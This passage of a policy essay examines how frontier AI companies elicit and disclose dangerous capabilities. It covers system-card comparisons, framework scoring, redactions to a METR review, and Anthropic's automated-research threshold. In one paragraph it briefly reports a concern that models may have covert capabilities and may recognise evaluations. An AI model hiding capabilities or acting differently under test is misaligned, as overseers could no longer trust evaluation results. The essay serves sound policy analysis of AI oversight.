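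OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 shows how a company can act on a lower bound. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had concluded, from expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, that it could not rule out critical capabilities in computer security. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. A few days of testing can be enough to raise concern about a capability, but ruling one out takes much more work, and the framework's statement about lower bounds doesn't specify how much.

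According to Business Standard, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on model evaluations, and the company tests its Gemini models with automated assessments and human red-teaming. Its researchers have defined elicitation by the effort a motivated bad actor would make, which is close to Anthropic's 2024 rule. The company's reports describe its practices more concretely.

### What three system cards disclosed

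The Future of Life Institute compared what companies had reported in its November 2025 indicator. The models are now old, but they allow a comparison of three companies at about the same time. The institute groups biological tests with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, which the table calls weapons tests:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons tests: model version | Helpful-only versions | Helpful-only versions "where relevant" | None recorded |
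| Weapons tests: prompts and tools | Prompts revised after studying failures; tools and agent software | Prompting and scaffolds "where relevant" | Open-ended prompts over several turns |
| Weapons tests: attempts | 5 on a long virology test | None recorded | None recorded |
| Security tests: tools and software | Code editor and terminal; on one benchmark, software that resets the task and summarises old material | Tools | Tools; a scaffold with step-by-step reasoning and reflection |
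| Security tests: attempts | None recorded | 12 | 10 to 50 |
| Security tests: token budget | Flexible limits | None recorded | None recorded |

Anthropic's disclosures are the most complete for weapons tests. The institute notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 didn't specify which evaluations used helpful-only versions, scaffolds or special prompts. A reader therefore can't tell whether a low score means the model refused many of the questions or didn't know the answers.

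The different numbers of attempts also make results harder to compare. The number recorded for Gemini ranges from 10 to 50. A model with a 5% chance of solving each challenge on each attempt would score 40% with 10 attempts and 92% with 50.

A reader also cannot convert GPT-5's score for 12 attempts into a score for one attempt or a hundred, because the conversion depends on how the successes were spread over the challenges. The system card could fix this by reporting the number of successes on each challenge.

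The figures for Google DeepMind's tests of machine-learning research are a good example of more informative reporting. The institute records 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Each set totals about 32 hours, so a reader can compare many short attempts with fewer long ones over the same total time. The institute records no such figures for the company's weapons or security tests.

None of the institute's entries includes a numerical token budget or the hours and expertise put into improving elicitation. The only fine-tuning they mention is for helpful-only versions. A company can do more fine-tuning than this, as OpenAI did when it trained a model on biology and security tasks for its study of gpt-oss. Customers couldn't retrain Claude or Gemini as freely as gpt-oss, but someone who stole the weights could.

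The indicator is marked "Not Mentioned" for five other models: Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Their developers may have done elicitation work without describing it, so this is evidence about their reporting but only weak evidence about their testing. The weights of Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6 are public, which gives readers particular reason to ask how hard the developers tried to elicit capabilities before release.

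Some arguments in Anthropic's newer Risk Reports need an upper bound on capability. One of the main claims in the August *Risk Report* (2026) is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company acknowledges, among other limitations, that those capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. Either would make low scores less reassuring, and readers need the details of the elicitation to judge by how much.

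### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, examined what companies promise, while the Future of Life Institute examined what they report. Stelling and colleagues compared the twelve frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria and gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

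Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the AI company Cohere had the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion:

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
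| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |
| Overall | 54% | 18% |

Elicitation is only a small part of the criteria, so Anthropic's 34% mostly reflects other commitments. The study scores written commitments, which may differ from what a company does, and it checks whether they exist more than whether they are good. Anthropic also rewrote its commitments in 2026, after they were scored. The ranking could easily change if someone scored the current texts.

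Combining the best commitments from all twelve companies would earn a score of only 39% for risk analysis, which includes the thresholds for action and the safety margins built into them. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the practices needed here may still be under development, whereas companies can copy governance from other industries. This gives some support to Anthropic's argument that the science was too immature for a fixed buffer, but it doesn't explain why a policy should leave out simpler matters, such as which version of the model evaluators will test.

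Stelling and colleagues object most to wording that lets companies decide later what to do. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to predict what a company will do or to check later whether it kept a promise. They also found that some commitments had been weakened without clear justification. They say outsiders need a log of changes, with reasons, to tell sensible revisions from unjustified weakening. Anthropic's changelog explains the 2024 changes to elicitation well, but for the 2026 rewrite it only refers readers to a separate explanation.

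California law may encourage developers to describe elicitation vaguely. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that used 20 million tokens per task after promising 50 million would plainly have broken its promise, but it would run little risk of a fine if it had promised only "appropriate" elicitation.

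### Why companies hold details back

Anthropic lists four main reasons for redacting a Risk Report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to explain it briefly. Anthropic aims to make its Risk Reports more thorough than the system cards it publishes with new models. It lets a report describe the situation up to 30 days earlier so that staff don't have to add recent changes at short notice.

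These reasons apply more strongly to some details than to others. A prompt that gets a model to design a pathogen could help an attacker, and a scaffold that greatly improves a model is valuable to competitors. Knowing the number of attempts or the token limit would help either of them much less. Those figures should also take little effort to collect, since evaluators need them to run the test.

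In November 2026, a dispute arose over Anthropic's redactions to a METR report. METR had spent months examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with access to internal data and staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, on why the company removed a lot from the report. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive. He also argued that publishing them might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would add to the risks METR was worried about.

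In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi quotes METR's statement that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. He regrets that the redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Readers could see that METR had found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration of AI R&D, but they couldn't check its reasoning.

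McCandlish's argument is stronger for a list of research methods that work than it would be for most details of elicitation. But the two overlap when the capability is AI research, because software that gets more research out of a model also speeds up AI research.

Outside reviewers who see a report's private version can partly make up for its redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research. One way to meet that threshold is for AI to double the pace of progress. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

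Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

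This difference may affect whether Anthropic has to get an external review. It must obtain a full one when a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, one that has crossed the threshold for automated research. It isn't clear that this requirement applies if the company has met the threshold but none of its models has. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in any case, and it also has to approve the choice of reviewers.

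Such a review would tell the public only somewhat more about elicitation. Reviewers receive the report with almost nothing removed, have about 30 days to comment, and must judge whether it contains enough information to assess the risks. But the policy does not give them access to the model. They might learn that Anthropic allowed five attempts at a virology question, and object that five was too few, but they could not test how the model would do with fifty.
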